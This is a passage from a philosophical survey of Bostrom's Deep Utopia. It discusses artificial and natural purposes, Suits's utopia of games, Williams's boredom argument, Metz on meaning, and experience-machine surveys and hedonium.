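Many activities also need a goal. Nobody can play golf without trying to get a ball into a hole, although nobody needs the ball to be there. Bostrom calls this kind of goal an artificial purpose. A golfer wants to get the ball into all eighteen holes herself, using a club. If she only wanted it to end up in each hole, she could carry it there or have a machine do it. Because her goal includes the means she may use, a machine can't achieve it for her.

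The same approach would work for almost any activity. People could build houses, cross oceans or prove theorems under rules that barred help from machines, and Bostrom thinks AI could design new challenges to suit people's enhanced abilities. They would have plenty to do, but none of it would need doing, which is why he adds a fifth ring.

### Purposes that people don't have to make up

Bostrom contrasts artificial purposes with natural ones, which a person doesn't simply make up for herself. He expects most of the natural purposes that remain to come from other people and shared traditions, a source he calls sociocultural entanglement.

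Suppose Anna wants Ben to have what he wants, and Ben wants her to write a speech for his wedding. A machine might write a funnier speech, but it wouldn't be the one he wants. Similarly, if Anna has promised to cook dinner for Ben herself, she can't keep her promise by sending a robot.

Some traditions also require people to take part. Robots could perform a religious ritual perfectly in an empty temple, but this would hardly count as keeping the religion alive. Family obligations can outlast the people who created them. If a grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, a machine can't do that for them.

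Bostrom expects people to notice more reasons like these once the urgent problems have gone. He calls them quiet values and compares them to stars, which are still there during the day but can't be seen because the sun is so bright. It would be wrong to fuss over the grace of one's daily habits while a neighbour was starving. If nobody were starving, it might make sense to care much more about living gracefully or honouring one's ancestors.

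Rivalry could also survive, since no technology can give everyone high status. In the Overcoming Bias post *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom mainly considers what people like himself would want and says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. This is a fair criticism of the book's range of purposes, but it also suggests that a solved world might contain more natural purposes than Bostrom describes, including some unpleasant ones.

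People could also give one another purposes as gifts. Ben might adopt a wish that only Anna could fulfil, to give her something useful to do. In the version described by Astral Codex Ten, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Mount Everest, and can use technology to make the sadness real. The reviewer finds this "a little gimmicky". Suppose Ben wishes for Anna to climb Everest. If he adopted the wish only to help her, and she climbs only to satisfy it, neither has an independent reason to care whether she reaches the top. With autopotency, Ben could also drop the wish, and Anna would no longer need to climb.

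He could also delete his wish for a wedding speech, but he would have little reason to. He wants the speech because he values Anna's friendship, and losing the wish wouldn't give him what he values. The grandmother's hope is also a better source of purpose than the Everest pledge, because she had her own reasons for wanting to be remembered. Other people's wishes seem to give us real purposes only when they have some point besides keeping us busy.

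### A utopia of games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits had already imagined a society in which only artificial purposes remained. In Aesop's fable, the ant works through the summer while the grasshopper plays, and the grasshopper has no food when winter comes. Suits makes the Grasshopper the hero. Vossen (2020) reads the Grasshopper's search for a definition of games as part of a larger dialogue about the ideal of existence, in which the ant stands for work and the Grasshopper for play.

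Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." His full definition has four parts, which the high jump can illustrate:

- The prelusory goal is a state of affairs that someone can describe without mentioning the game. For a high jumper, it is to be on the other side of a bar.
- The lusory means are the methods that the rules allow, such as jumping from one foot.
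- The constitutive rules forbid more efficient methods, such as walking round the bar or using a ladder.
- The lusory attitude is the player's acceptance of these rules because they make the activity possible.

Without the last part, an ordinary inconvenience could count as a game. A woman who takes the stairs because the lift is broken isn't playing, but she may be if the lift works and she climbs forty floors to see whether she can. In a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2026), Suits observes that needless obstacles seem irrational everywhere except in games, where they are essential.

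Suits then asks what people would do if machines met all their needs and every scientific question already had an answer. He imagines John Striver, who grows bored and takes up carpentry. Anyone can have a house instantly, so Striver is choosing a slower way to build one for the sake of the activity, which makes it a game by Suits's definition. William Seeker, who tries to solve a scientific problem when he could look up the answer, is also playing a game. Suits concludes that what we now call work could survive in utopia only as a game, and that playing games is the ideal of existence.

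Suits's argument about Striver and Seeker is convincing, but his conclusion goes further. Two friends talking by a fire have not set themselves any obstacles, and neither has someone listening to a quartet. Suits argues that art would lose its subject once people had nothing to strive for or fear. That may be true of tragedies, but it is harder to believe of a quartet, and Bostrom's rings leave room for both friendship and music. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, calls Suits's conclusion about play and the good life "quixotic", and notes that scholars who cite the book often mention only the definition.

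Suits had doubts of his own. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people like Striver and Seeker decide that life is hardly worth living if it is merely a game. They begin to persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. Their utopia collapses because they can't bear knowing that nothing they do is necessary.

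### Danaher's two utopias

John Danaher, a philosopher and legal scholar, draws on Suits in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He welcomes the end of paid work but worries that automation will break the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. He considers two responses. In a cyborg utopia, people merge with technology so that they can keep up with machines and continue to make a difference. In a virtual utopia, they leave the practical world largely to machines and devote themselves to games and other activities in which little is at stake. These activities needn't take place inside a computer, so a chess club could be part of a virtual utopia.

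Danaher prefers the virtual utopia to the cyborg utopia. The technology for becoming a cyborg may be a long way off, and people who enhanced themselves to stay useful might prolong the competition for work that automation could have ended. But the cyborg utopia is attractive because people who could still cure diseases or discover new laws of nature wouldn't need to invent a purpose.

On Bostrom's assumptions, that attraction wouldn't last. An enhanced doctor might cure malaria as well as any machine, but a solved world would have no malaria to cure. Becoming a cyborg could keep someone useful while humanity still had practical problems. After that, they would have to look for purpose where everyone else does.

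### Can an artificial purpose replace a real one?

In some respects, an artificial purpose can do as much for a person as a real one. Someone who climbs a mountain for sport may need the same skill and courage as a doctor who climbs it to reach an injured shepherd, and both may feel proud when they reach the top.

Suppose a doctor is climbing a mountain to save an injured shepherd, and another woman is climbing it for sport. If a helicopter offers them a lift, the doctor should accept at once, but the other woman will probably refuse because she wants to climb. A shortcut helps with a real purpose like the doctor's but defeats an artificial one like the other woman's. So anyone who wants to preserve the doctor's kind of purpose must hope that people keep having accidents and that no easier way to help them turns up, which a good doctor wouldn't hope for. This is a strong reason not to keep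 the world's problems just to give people something to do. It doesn't show that climbing for sport is as good as saving a life, because the shepherd needs the doctor and nobody needs the other woman to reach the top.

Playing with other people adds some natural purpose to a game's artificial one. A footballer's aim is as arbitrary as a golfer's, but her team-mates rely on her, and a whole town may be miserable if she misses a penalty. This is a better example than the Everest pledge because the supporters love the team and did not take up football to give her something to do.

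Danger is less helpful as a source of purpose. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where the technology of utopia would not work, so that a climber who fell into a crevasse could really die. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten likes this idea more than any other in the book, but asks what should happen if the dying climber changes her mind and begs for rescue. Even if people could settle that question, the risk would only give her a reason to climb carefully, not a reason to climb in the first place.

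The same reviewer doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could calculate from your genes and training exactly how much you would be able to lift in two years, a weightlifting contest would hold little suspense. If everyone had an artificial body, the result might depend on who had bought the best one. This is a serious problem for elite competition, but it matters less to people who lift for satisfaction, and many amateur runners already enter races they know they will lose.

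Computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades, yet millions of people still enjoy the game, so a pastime doesn't become worthless just because a machine is better at it. But most of those people also have jobs to do or families who depend on them, so chess doesn't have to be their reason to get up every morning. Suits's vision concerns people who have nothing except games, and the popularity of chess is little evidence of how they would cope.

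People in utopia might also need less purpose than Bostrom assumes. Bayesian Investor thinks Bostrom's brief remark that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose is a stronger point than his main arguments. Bostrom's theory of meaning in life allows for meaning without useful results. Most people alive today don't transform society or make a contribution that nobody else could make. If their lives are good anyway, it would be odd to demand more from life in utopia.

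Many people are needed in small ways, by a child or a sick friend, and games alone can't replace this part of purpose. A solved world could still offer some of it. Ben, for example, would still want Anna to write his speech, though his life would go perfectly well if she didn't. That could be enough for someone who wants her efforts to matter to the people she loves, but not for a doctor who wants patients to depend on her, unless she used her autopotency to stop wanting that.

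## Boredom, interest and meaning in very long lives

People who found plenty to do in a solved world might still get tired of doing it, since their lives could last a thousand years or more. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that anyone with a human character would eventually find an endless life unbearable.

His example comes from a play by Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček turned into an opera. Elina Makropulos is a singer whose father, a physician at the court of a sixteenth-century emperor, tried out an elixir of life on her. She has been 42 years old for three hundred years. Her health is perfect, but she has become cold and indifferent, and singing and silence are the same to her. When she has the chance to take the elixir again, she refuses and dies.

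Williams thought that people need "categorical desires" to have a reason to go on living. Most desires are conditional on being alive. Someone who expects to be alive next winter wants a warm coat, but wanting the coat gives her no reason to stay alive. If she wants to finish a novel or see her children grow up, she has something to live for. In a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher describes categorical desires as the projects around which people organise their sense of who they are.

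Williams's argument is a dilemma. If an immortal woman keeps her character, the same kinds of thing will keep happening to her until she has satisfied all her categorical desires or lost interest in them. Her character might instead keep changing, so that she always finds something new to want. But Williams held that immortality is worth wanting only if the person who survives is really her and that person's life makes sense in light of what she cares about now. An endless series of characters would fail the second condition and perhaps the first.

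Bostrom's comparison between enhancement and growing up is a reply to the second half of the dilemma. The first half concerns someone who stays much as she is. Danaher reports the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's complaint that Williams's examples are not really about immortality and, if persuasive, have a much wider significance. People can run out of reasons to live at sixty, and Elina did so within three and a half centuries. This makes the argument less distinctive as a case against living forever, but more relevant to utopia, where lives would be very long and, if the universe runs down, not endless.

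### Pleasures that people can repeat

John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality is Not so Bad* (1994) that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures, such as music, fine food, sex and prayer. Nobody wants another superb dinner immediately after finishing one, but the appetite returns. Other pleasures are self-exhausting. A man afraid of heights might climb a mountain to prove that he can, and never want to do it again.

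The blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020) points out that Fischer's reply requires people to space these pleasures suitably. A man who played the same quartet every hour would soon hate it, but if he came back to it every few years, with other music and other people in between, it is hard to see when he would have to tire of it.

Fischer shows that a very long life could stay pleasant, but Williams was asking for more than that. Wanting another good dinner seems to be a conditional desire, like wanting the coat. A prisoner serving a life sentence could look forward to dinner and still feel that he had nothing to live for. But plenty of old people with no unfinished projects are glad to wake up in the morning, and most of the elderly patients Bostrom cites would trade little or none of their remaining time for better health. Perhaps enough ordinary pleasures do give someone a reason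 to live, and Williams asked for too much.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, also distinguish self-focused desires, such as wanting to eat a warm chocolate chip cookie, from other-focused ones, such as wanting your child to enjoy one. The distinction helps Fischer's side, because new people can renew a desire that has worn out. For example, a woman of 600 may be tired of her own birthdays and still want to watch another child learn to walk.

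1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) offers a stronger candidate for a categorical desire that might never run out, a scientist's desire to discover how the universe works. It is hard to imagine her finishing. In Bostrom's solved world, however, machines may already have made every discovery worth making. She could spend centuries learning what they had found, but if she wanted to make the discoveries herself, there would be none worth making left.

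The philosopher A. G. Gorman defends a middle position. Gorman thinks that even the best version of Williams's argument doesn't rule out that a few people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

### When people can switch boredom off

A woman with autopotency, the power to alter her inner states at will, wouldn't have to hope that she had the right psychology for a long life, because she could give it to herself. She could keep her memories, friends and sense of humour and remove only her tendency to get bored. This seems to escape both halves of Williams's dilemma, since she would be neither bored nor a different person.

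Boredom is useful because it makes people stop doing things that are no longer worth doing. Bostrom suggests replacing the unpleasant feeling with a "prosthesis" that does the same job painlessly. One reader, in notes on Goodreads, compares the prosthesis to a warning light that would come on if she had been playing the same game for eleven years, so that she could decide what to do about it.

Williams had anticipated part of this. He thought boredom could resemble a perception, a way of noticing how little one's surroundings have to offer. If he was right, removing boredom would stop people from noticing when their surroundings were dull, without making those surroundings any more interesting. The remaining question is whether a life can be objectively uninteresting while the person living it enjoys every minute.

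In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Peer is a man who lives as software and has arranged for his enthusiasms to change at random intervals. His current passion is carving table legs. He has made 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Peer isn't bored, and by a hedonist's standards he is doing very well. Many people would still say that something has gone wrong with his life, and the problem can't be how he feels about it.

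Astral Codex Ten notes that technology could also supply the sense of profound meaning that some people report after taking MDMA. The remaining worry, according to the reviewer, is that this would be cheating, because people in utopia might feel fascinated and fulfilled when their circumstances didn't justify it.

### Three values that are easy to run together

Bostrom distinguishes how interesting a life is from how fulfilled and how rich it is. Fulfilment depends on how far someone uses her potential. Richness depends on how many different things happen in her life and how closely they involve her own choices. A gifted pianist who spends her life as a spy may have a rich and interesting life while leaving her greatest gift unused. A monk who masters a single form of prayer may be fulfilled without having a rich life in this sense.

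According to the Goodreads notes, Bostrom is optimistic about fulfilment and richness. Enhanced people would have enormous abilities to use, and something like a very well-designed video game could give them a varied life in which their decisions had consequences. Interestingness is harder to sustain because it may depend on novelty, which may run out.

Suppose that interest depends on variety. A planet with thousands of different cultures is then interesting, but a universe containing ten billion exact copies of that planet might be rather dull, even though life on each copy would be just as absorbing. The same problem arises over time. A person could live a highly varied century, then have her memory wiped and live it again, forty times. Whether her life was interesting depends on whether we look at one century or all of them, and it isn't obvious which we should choose. We may care about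 variety at several scales at once.

Variety also has to be of the right kind to prevent boredom. There are about 8 × 10^67 ways to order a pack of cards, so someone who had shuffled one every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have seen the same order twice. She would still have been very bored. We therefore can't say whether interesting experiences will run out until we say which differences make experiences interesting.

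Interest might instead come from discovery. On the loosest standard, any new information is enough, so counting to a number nobody has reached before would qualify. On a very strict standard, a discovery must be important, useful and new to everyone, and the person who makes it must be looking for it for the sake of some further goal. Discoveries of that kind would eventually run out. People couldn't make them last longer by delaying them, because delaying a useful discovery to keep life interesting would turn the search into a game.

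Bostrom replies that most people never discover anything by the strict standard, and we don't think their lives are worthless. This shows that a good life doesn't require such discoveries, but something might still be lost if they became impossible. Most people will never compose a great symphony, but many would be sorry to learn that nobody would ever compose another.

If the novelty that matters is novelty to the person, life is most interesting in infancy. Bostrom tells his students that his lectures will probably never interest them as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. Adults are compensated by being able to understand far more than babies can. He also thinks that much of our nostalgia for childhood has other causes, such as that children spend their days playing while other people look after them, and don't yet know that their parents will die. If he is right,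 most of us have already coped with the steepest fall in novelty we will ever face.

Art presents a similar problem on a larger scale. Machines could produce new works faster than anyone could enjoy them, but Bostrom is unsure whether the number of works worth making is limited. He suggests that people who ran out could adjust their standards and learn to care about finer distinctions. Whether that would be cheating depends on how they did it. A wine taster who learns to detect real differences between two vineyards has found something new to enjoy. If she edited her brain to be thrilled by any wine, she would be doing what Peer did with table legs.

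Some pleasures don't need novelty. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom allows that a reader might exhaust the interest of Shakespeare in a few decades, but says that the 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, could be as good as one she drank a century earlier. Fischer makes the same point about repeatable pleasures. The example shows that enjoyment is renewable, but it doesn't show the same for interest, because tea was never a major source of it.

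Bostrom thinks that even a civilisation that could develop no further need not be monotonous. He compares it to a living kaleidoscope, whose patterns never stop changing under fixed rules. The pack of cards is a reason to be careful with this comparison, because a kaleidoscope stays absorbing only if the differences between its patterns are worth noticing.

### Yudkowsky's Fun Theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for his writing on the dangers of AI, addressed many of these questions in "Fun Theory", a series of essays he posted on the blog Overcoming Bias and completed in January 2009. He asked how much fun the universe could hold, and whether people who lived for millions of years would use it up.

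Yudkowsky was less willing than Bostrom to give up boredom. "In Praise of Boredom" describes a hypothetical powerful mind that never gets bored. It would work out which single experience it valued most and then repeat that experience for as long as the universe lasted. Yudkowsky thought that such a future would be worth almost nothing by human standards, and that our dislike of repetition is therefore one of our values and not just a nuisance. Bostrom's prosthesis would preserve some of that value, since it would still signal repetition, but its light would be easier to ignore than boredom.

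In "Complex Novelty", Yudkowsky points out that each table leg Peer carves differs slightly from the last but teaches him nothing new. He argues that a new problem is worth having if solving it teaches you something the old problems didn't. This standard rules out the shuffled cards, but it also implies that a mind of fixed size will eventually run out of fun, because it can hold only so many lessons. Yudkowsky's solution is for minds to grow, slowly enough for people to enjoy each stage. This raises the second half of Williams's dilemma again, because the strength of the solution depends on whether somebody can grow for a million years and still be pursuing anything she cared about at the start.

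Yudkowsky was also more reluctant to accept redundancy than Bostrom, who takes it as his starting point. Yudkowsky's "Amputation of Destiny" criticises the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, because its superintelligent Minds have turned its humans into minor characters in their own story. He thought it might be wiser not to create beings that overshadowed us.

### Meaning without usefulness

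A person could have an interesting, rich and fulfilled life and still wonder what the point of it was. Bostrom says that when people name the meaning of their lives, they declare "what they stand for, and what they are ultimately up to" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). To find out whether anyone in utopia could say this, he turns to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who has written extensively on meaning in life.

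In his inaugural lecture, published in the Mail & Guardian (2010), Metz starts with three examples of things that would give a life great meaning: saving thousands of Jewish children from the Warsaw Ghetto, working out how the universe began, and writing the Great American Novel. He argues that we are far more certain these things give life meaning than we are that God exists or that they will have excellent long-term consequences. He concludes that it would be incoherent to hold that their meaning ultimately depends on either.

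In *Meaning in Life* (2013), Metz proposes that a person's life is more meaningful the more she positively orients her reason towards the fundamental conditions of human existence. A condition is fundamental if it is responsible for much else. Natural selection explains much about living things, so Charles Darwin's work on it was more meaningful than counting the hairs on a dog. A rescuer protects people's ability to reason and choose, on which almost everything else in their lives depends. A novelist writes about subjects such as love and death, which shape most lives.

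A solved world would undermine all three examples, because no children would need rescuing, physicists would have nothing left to explain, and a machine could write a better novel. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that life in utopia would lack a crucial ingredient of meaning on Metz's theory, because people would no longer produce value by orienting themselves towards the good. But he thinks they could still orient themselves towards it by being virtuous people who love and appreciate the good around them. Utopia would contain far more good to love than our world does, and he asks why that shouldn't be enough.

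He develops the idea into a theory of his own, which he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". A purpose is the meaning of someone's life if and only if it meets three conditions, which a Goodreads reviewer quotes from the book:

1. The purpose is encompassing for her. Keeping a religious tradition alive could qualify if it shaped how she spent her weeks and brought up her children. A weekly game of tennis would not.
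2. She has strong reason to embrace it. Enthusiasm is not sufficient, so Rawls's grass-counting mathematician would probably fail this condition however much he loved his work.
3. The reason comes from a context of justification outside her mundane existence. A plan to get rich and live comfortably fails, because it is justified by her own everyday wants. A duty to God or to a great moral cause could pass.

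None of the conditions requires a person to achieve anything that a machine couldn't. A woman might devote her life to loving what is good, and if the good deserves her devotion, she has a strong reason that doesn't come from her private needs. The third condition also helps to explain why games seemed inadequate in Suits's vision, since a golfer wants the ball in the hole because she has decided to play golf.

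Appreciation seems to be a real source of meaning, even when it doesn't lead to action. A father whose grown-up daughter is thriving without him can go on loving her, and his love doesn't become empty because she needs nothing. Someone who claimed to love children and watched one drown would not be virtuous, but that is because the child needed help, and in utopia no child would. Appreciation is probably a smaller source of meaning than the achievements on Metz's list, since we don't usually think that reading Darwin's work gives a life as much meaning as producing it.

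The second and third conditions could also be hard to meet, because the reasons have to be good ones. Astral Codex Ten asks what would happen to religious purposes if people became intelligent enough to work out which religion, if any, is true. If none is, then on Bostrom's theory devotion to God would no longer give anyone's life meaning. If one religion were correct in every detail, the reviewer thinks going to church might feel like filing a tax return. The second outcome seems less serious, since a believer who knew exactly why she worshipped could still have good reasons to do it.

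### Weighing meaning against everything else

Bostrom also argues that even if utopian lives had less meaning, they would be so rich in beauty and pleasure that they could make up for the loss. Hammerton objects that the book contains no account of how to weigh different sources of value against one another. Without one, nobody can tell whether the added beauty and pleasure would be enough. He also points out that Bostrom never systematically defends his theory of meaning against its rivals.

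Whether a utopian life is better than an ordinary one can depend on how we combine enjoyment and meaning. Suppose an ordinary good life scores 10 for each, while a utopian life scores 1,000 for enjoyment and 1 for meaning. If we add the scores, the utopian life is better by 1,001 to 20. If a life is only as good as its lower score, the ordinary life is better by 10 to 1. Bostrom's case depends on something closer to adding the scores, but he doesn't argue for it.

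Hammerton suggests Bostrom might reply that he never set out to settle technical questions in value theory. That would excuse the omission in a book meant to help people think, but it leaves the optimism less secure, particularly as Bostrom told Greenberg that life in a solved world might require people to give up some values. The two lines of defence, and therefore Hammerton's two complaints, are closely connected. If Bostrom's theory of meaning is right, there may be little loss to weigh, but if Metz's is right, the weighing matters a great deal.

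In a direct reply to the book, Agatonović (2025) argues that Bostrom overlooks an intrinsic connection between work and the meaning and values in human life. If he is right, the loss would be much greater. He notes that work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation, and he fears that a world run by autonomous machines could leave humanity enslaved by its own ideas. But if work matters because people realise themselves through it, other demanding activities might serve the same purpose. To show that they couldn't, he would need to explain what work adds that an enhanced person couldn't find in music, friendship or raising a child.

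Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, gives a better reason to think that some losses can't be compensated. He is writing about the coming decades, when machines may have taken many jobs but most people still have one, rather than about Bostrom's solved world. He argues that meaning depends on a person's history. A nurse who loses her job after thirty years may find painting absorbing, and painting may even be the better activity, but it can't replace the particular life she had built around her patients and colleagues.

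People born into a solved world would have no such career to lose, so only those who lived through the change would suffer this kind of loss, perhaps for centuries. They could use autopotency to stop missing their old lives. But some would regard their attachment to those lives as part of who they are, and for them, removing it would be the kind of change that Williams thought nobody had reason to want.

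## Pleasure, contact with reality and conscious experience

A woman who used autopotency to stop missing her old career would feel better, but whether she would be better off depends on which account of wellbeing is right. At present, which account is right rarely affects what people should do, because health and money are means to nearly everything that is good in itself under any of the accounts.

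A mature civilisation could produce each good directly, without the usual means. Bostrom assumes that human nature will become "fully malleable", and anyone who can redesign a mind can give it one good without the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that future beings might live in bliss without knowledge, friendship or beauty, or satisfy all their preferences while feeling very little. Engineers could presumably also build a being that achieved great things and enjoyed none of them. The best kind of being to create would then depend on which account of wellbeing is correct.

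### Nozick's machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick separated pleasure from everything else by imagining a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain and think you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You would choose your experiences in advance and, once inside, forget that a machine was producing them. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside.

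The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If only experiences matter to how well your life goes for you, a machine life with better experiences would be better for you than your real one.
2. Most people would refuse to plug in, even when they consider only their own good.
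3. The best explanation is that they value contact with reality for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of so many people valuing it is that it really is good for people.
5. So experiences are not all that matters, and hedonism is false.

The argument threatens any theory on which nothing outside a person's experience can affect her wellbeing, and hedonism is the best known of these. Steps 3 and 4 are not conclusive. Most people value wealth, for instance, but it doesn't follow that everyone should.

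Nozick gave several reasons for refusing. We want to do things, not only experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank is "an indeterminate blob" (quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine*), neither brave nor kind. And the machine would confine us to a reality made by humans. Bramble (2016), in *Experience Machine*, thinks it misreads Nozick to treat these reasons as his argument for refusing. If so, his argument depends heavily on how readers react to the story.

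Nozick also imagined a transformation machine, which would make us whatever kind of person we wanted to be, and a result machine, which would produce any effect we wanted on the world. He thought these machines would still disturb us because they would live our lives for us. In Bostrom's solved world, people have something close to both. Autopotency could make them brave or witty, and AI could bring about the results they wanted. Nozick's objection could therefore apply to them even if they lived entirely in the real world.

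### What people choose, and why

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers put Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and only 16% chose the machine. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused had not accepted the scenario as described. Some worried, for example, that the machine might break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had told readers to ignore.

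People might also prefer reality because it is the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in his 2010 paper "If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?" by reversing the thought experiment, much as Bostrom and Ord do in their reversal test. He asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and that they could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results for three versions, each given to 24 students. When the students were told nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay in the machine. When they were told they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87% stayed. When they were told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50% stayed.

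The prison version is poor evidence of status quo bias, because a person with no such bias could prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The Monaco version is better, since half the students turned down a life that sounds more luxurious than their own. But going to Monaco would also have meant losing everyone they knew, and Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, suggests this loss could explain most or all of the effect.

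De Brigard's design also made the machine the status quo, so any bias towards the status quo now favoured it. Weijers tried to remove this bias with a story about a stranger called Boris. Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked 77 students which choice would be best for Boris himself, leaving aside his family and friends. About 55% chose the machine.

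That is about 40 percentage points more than chose Nozick's machine, and Weijers changed the story in stages. Removing irrelevant factors accounted for 16 points. Asking people to choose for a stranger instead of themselves added 12, and dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality added another 12. Only the last change was aimed purely at status quo bias, though choosing for a stranger probably reduces it too, so on these figures the bias explains between 12 and 24 of the 40 points. Weijers had earlier argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias was the best explanation of the refusal to plug in, which is more than his later figures support. Even with the bias reduced, 45% of the students chose reality for Boris, though it meant considerably less pleasure for him.

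*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) concludes that step 3 fails, because changes that shouldn't matter alter people's answers so much. But *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) argues that the students who chose the machine for Boris may also have valued reality, but valued great pleasure more. To test this, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose reality for him.

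The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. This matters less than it seems, because Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A stronger objection is that someone who was 95% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality if she would lose no pleasure by it, in case she is wrong. Rowland's result therefore suggests that few people are certain that contact with reality has no value, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

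Other people seem to be a large part of why many would refuse a more pleasant life in a machine. In a later survey by Weijers, 42% of 140 American adults thought they should accept a refined version of Nozick's experience machine. Another 101 were asked to imagine that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% of them thought they should accept.

This affects how we should judge a civilisation that lives mostly in simulations. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to virtual environments such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. But Second Life users meet real people, whereas Nozick's machine only simulates them. A shared virtual world could preserve its inhabitants' friendships, which on this evidence are much of the reason they are reluctant to leave reality.

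### Hedonium

Users of Nozick's machine seem to write novels and make friends. In 2021 K. Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being connected to a machine that provides a constant, heroin-like high and no virtual world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only 5.3% said this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Some may have imagined the users getting bored, which a machine of pure pleasure would prevent, and the comparison with heroin may have put others off.

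The extreme version of this future is hedonium, matter arranged solely to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. Hedonium might have no memories or relationships and never learn anything, because these would use energy that could produce more pleasure.

Suppose a city of a million contented people uses energy that could instead run hedonium with a thousand times as much pleasure. A hedonist who adds up pleasure has to say that the city achieves 0.1% of the value that was possible. Its marriages and orchestras count only for the pleasure they produce, which is much less than hedonium would produce with the same energy.

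Hedonism about wellbeing doesn't imply this by itself. The conclusion also requires that nothing except wellbeing matters and that the total view of populations is correct. A hedonist who is neutral about creating happy beings could leave the city alone, because nobody would be worse off if the hedonium were never made. Wanting to abolish suffering with technology doesn't commit anyone to the conclusion either. David Pearce's HedWeb manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, proposes to end suffering in all sentient life through genetic engineering and nanotechnology. But it also envisions maximising positive value, and a hedonist who took that literally would have no reason to stop at improving existing creatures.

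Objective-list theorists think hedonium lacks nearly everything worth having, but their lists usually include pleasure. Suppose the city scores 1 for pleasure and 9 for knowledge, friendship and the rest, while hedonium scores 1,000 for pleasure and 0 for everything else. If the scores add up, hedonium is worth 1,000 and the city 10. A list theorist who calls hedonium nearly worthless has to deny that goods add up in this way. She could say that pleasure is worth much only when it is pleasure in something worthwhile, such as a friend's company. This would explain why hedonium is worth so little, but it is harder to accept about a cat asleep in the sun, whose pleasure seems good for the cat whether or not it is pleasure in anything important. Or she could say that extra pleasure adds less and less value, but then she would have to explain why the enjoyment of the last million beings is worth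 less than that of the first million.

People can also reject hedonium while agreeing that only experience matters. Kraut (2024) uses "experientialism" for an account of wellbeing based on a person's inner life, and thinks Plato and Aristotle could have accepted such an account. They held that the experience of being a good human being belongs to a higher order of value than an oyster's pleasure in its food. If no amount of the lower value can match the higher, a galaxy of simple bliss could be worth less than one good person's inner life. An experientialist might then object to hedonium but not to Nozick's machine, provided life in the machine felt rich enough.

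Hedonists can fairly reply that nobody who finds hedonium repellent has felt anything like it. But hedonists haven't either, so they can't appeal to people who have experienced both that kind of pleasure and ordinary life, as Bostrom does when he cites elderly patients on the value of good health. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether pleasure can be worth having when nobody understands, loves or does anything. The surveys can't settle that, though Inglis's suggests that very few people would choose such a future.

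### A million copies

A future full of hedonium would probably repeat one experience over and over. Moorhouse and MacAskill trace this to moral views on which each parcel of resources adds to the world's value independently of the others. On these views, a single arrangement produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. The arrangement could be a whole planet lasting for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

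It matters whether a million copies of one perfect experience are worth a million times as much as one. That depends partly on whether they would count as a million experiences if nothing distinguished them from the inside. In a 2006 paper, "Quantity of Experience", Bostrom argued that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences. If they had only one, preventing suffering would often be pointless. In a large enough universe, an exact copy of any pain probably occurs somewhere else, so relieving one instance would not reduce the number of painful experiences.

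Even if a million copies of an experience count as a million experiences, each might add less value than the one before. If the first is worth 1, the second a half, the third a quarter, and so on, the total approaches 2 but never reaches it, so a million copies are worth less than twice as much as one. This rule fits the feeling that endless repetition is pointless, but it seems wrong for pain. Curing all but one of a million people with exactly the same terrible headache would be a great achievement, yet under this rule it would remove only about half the badness. Discounting copies also makes the value of a person's happiness depend on whether she has a duplicate in a galaxy nobody will ever visit.

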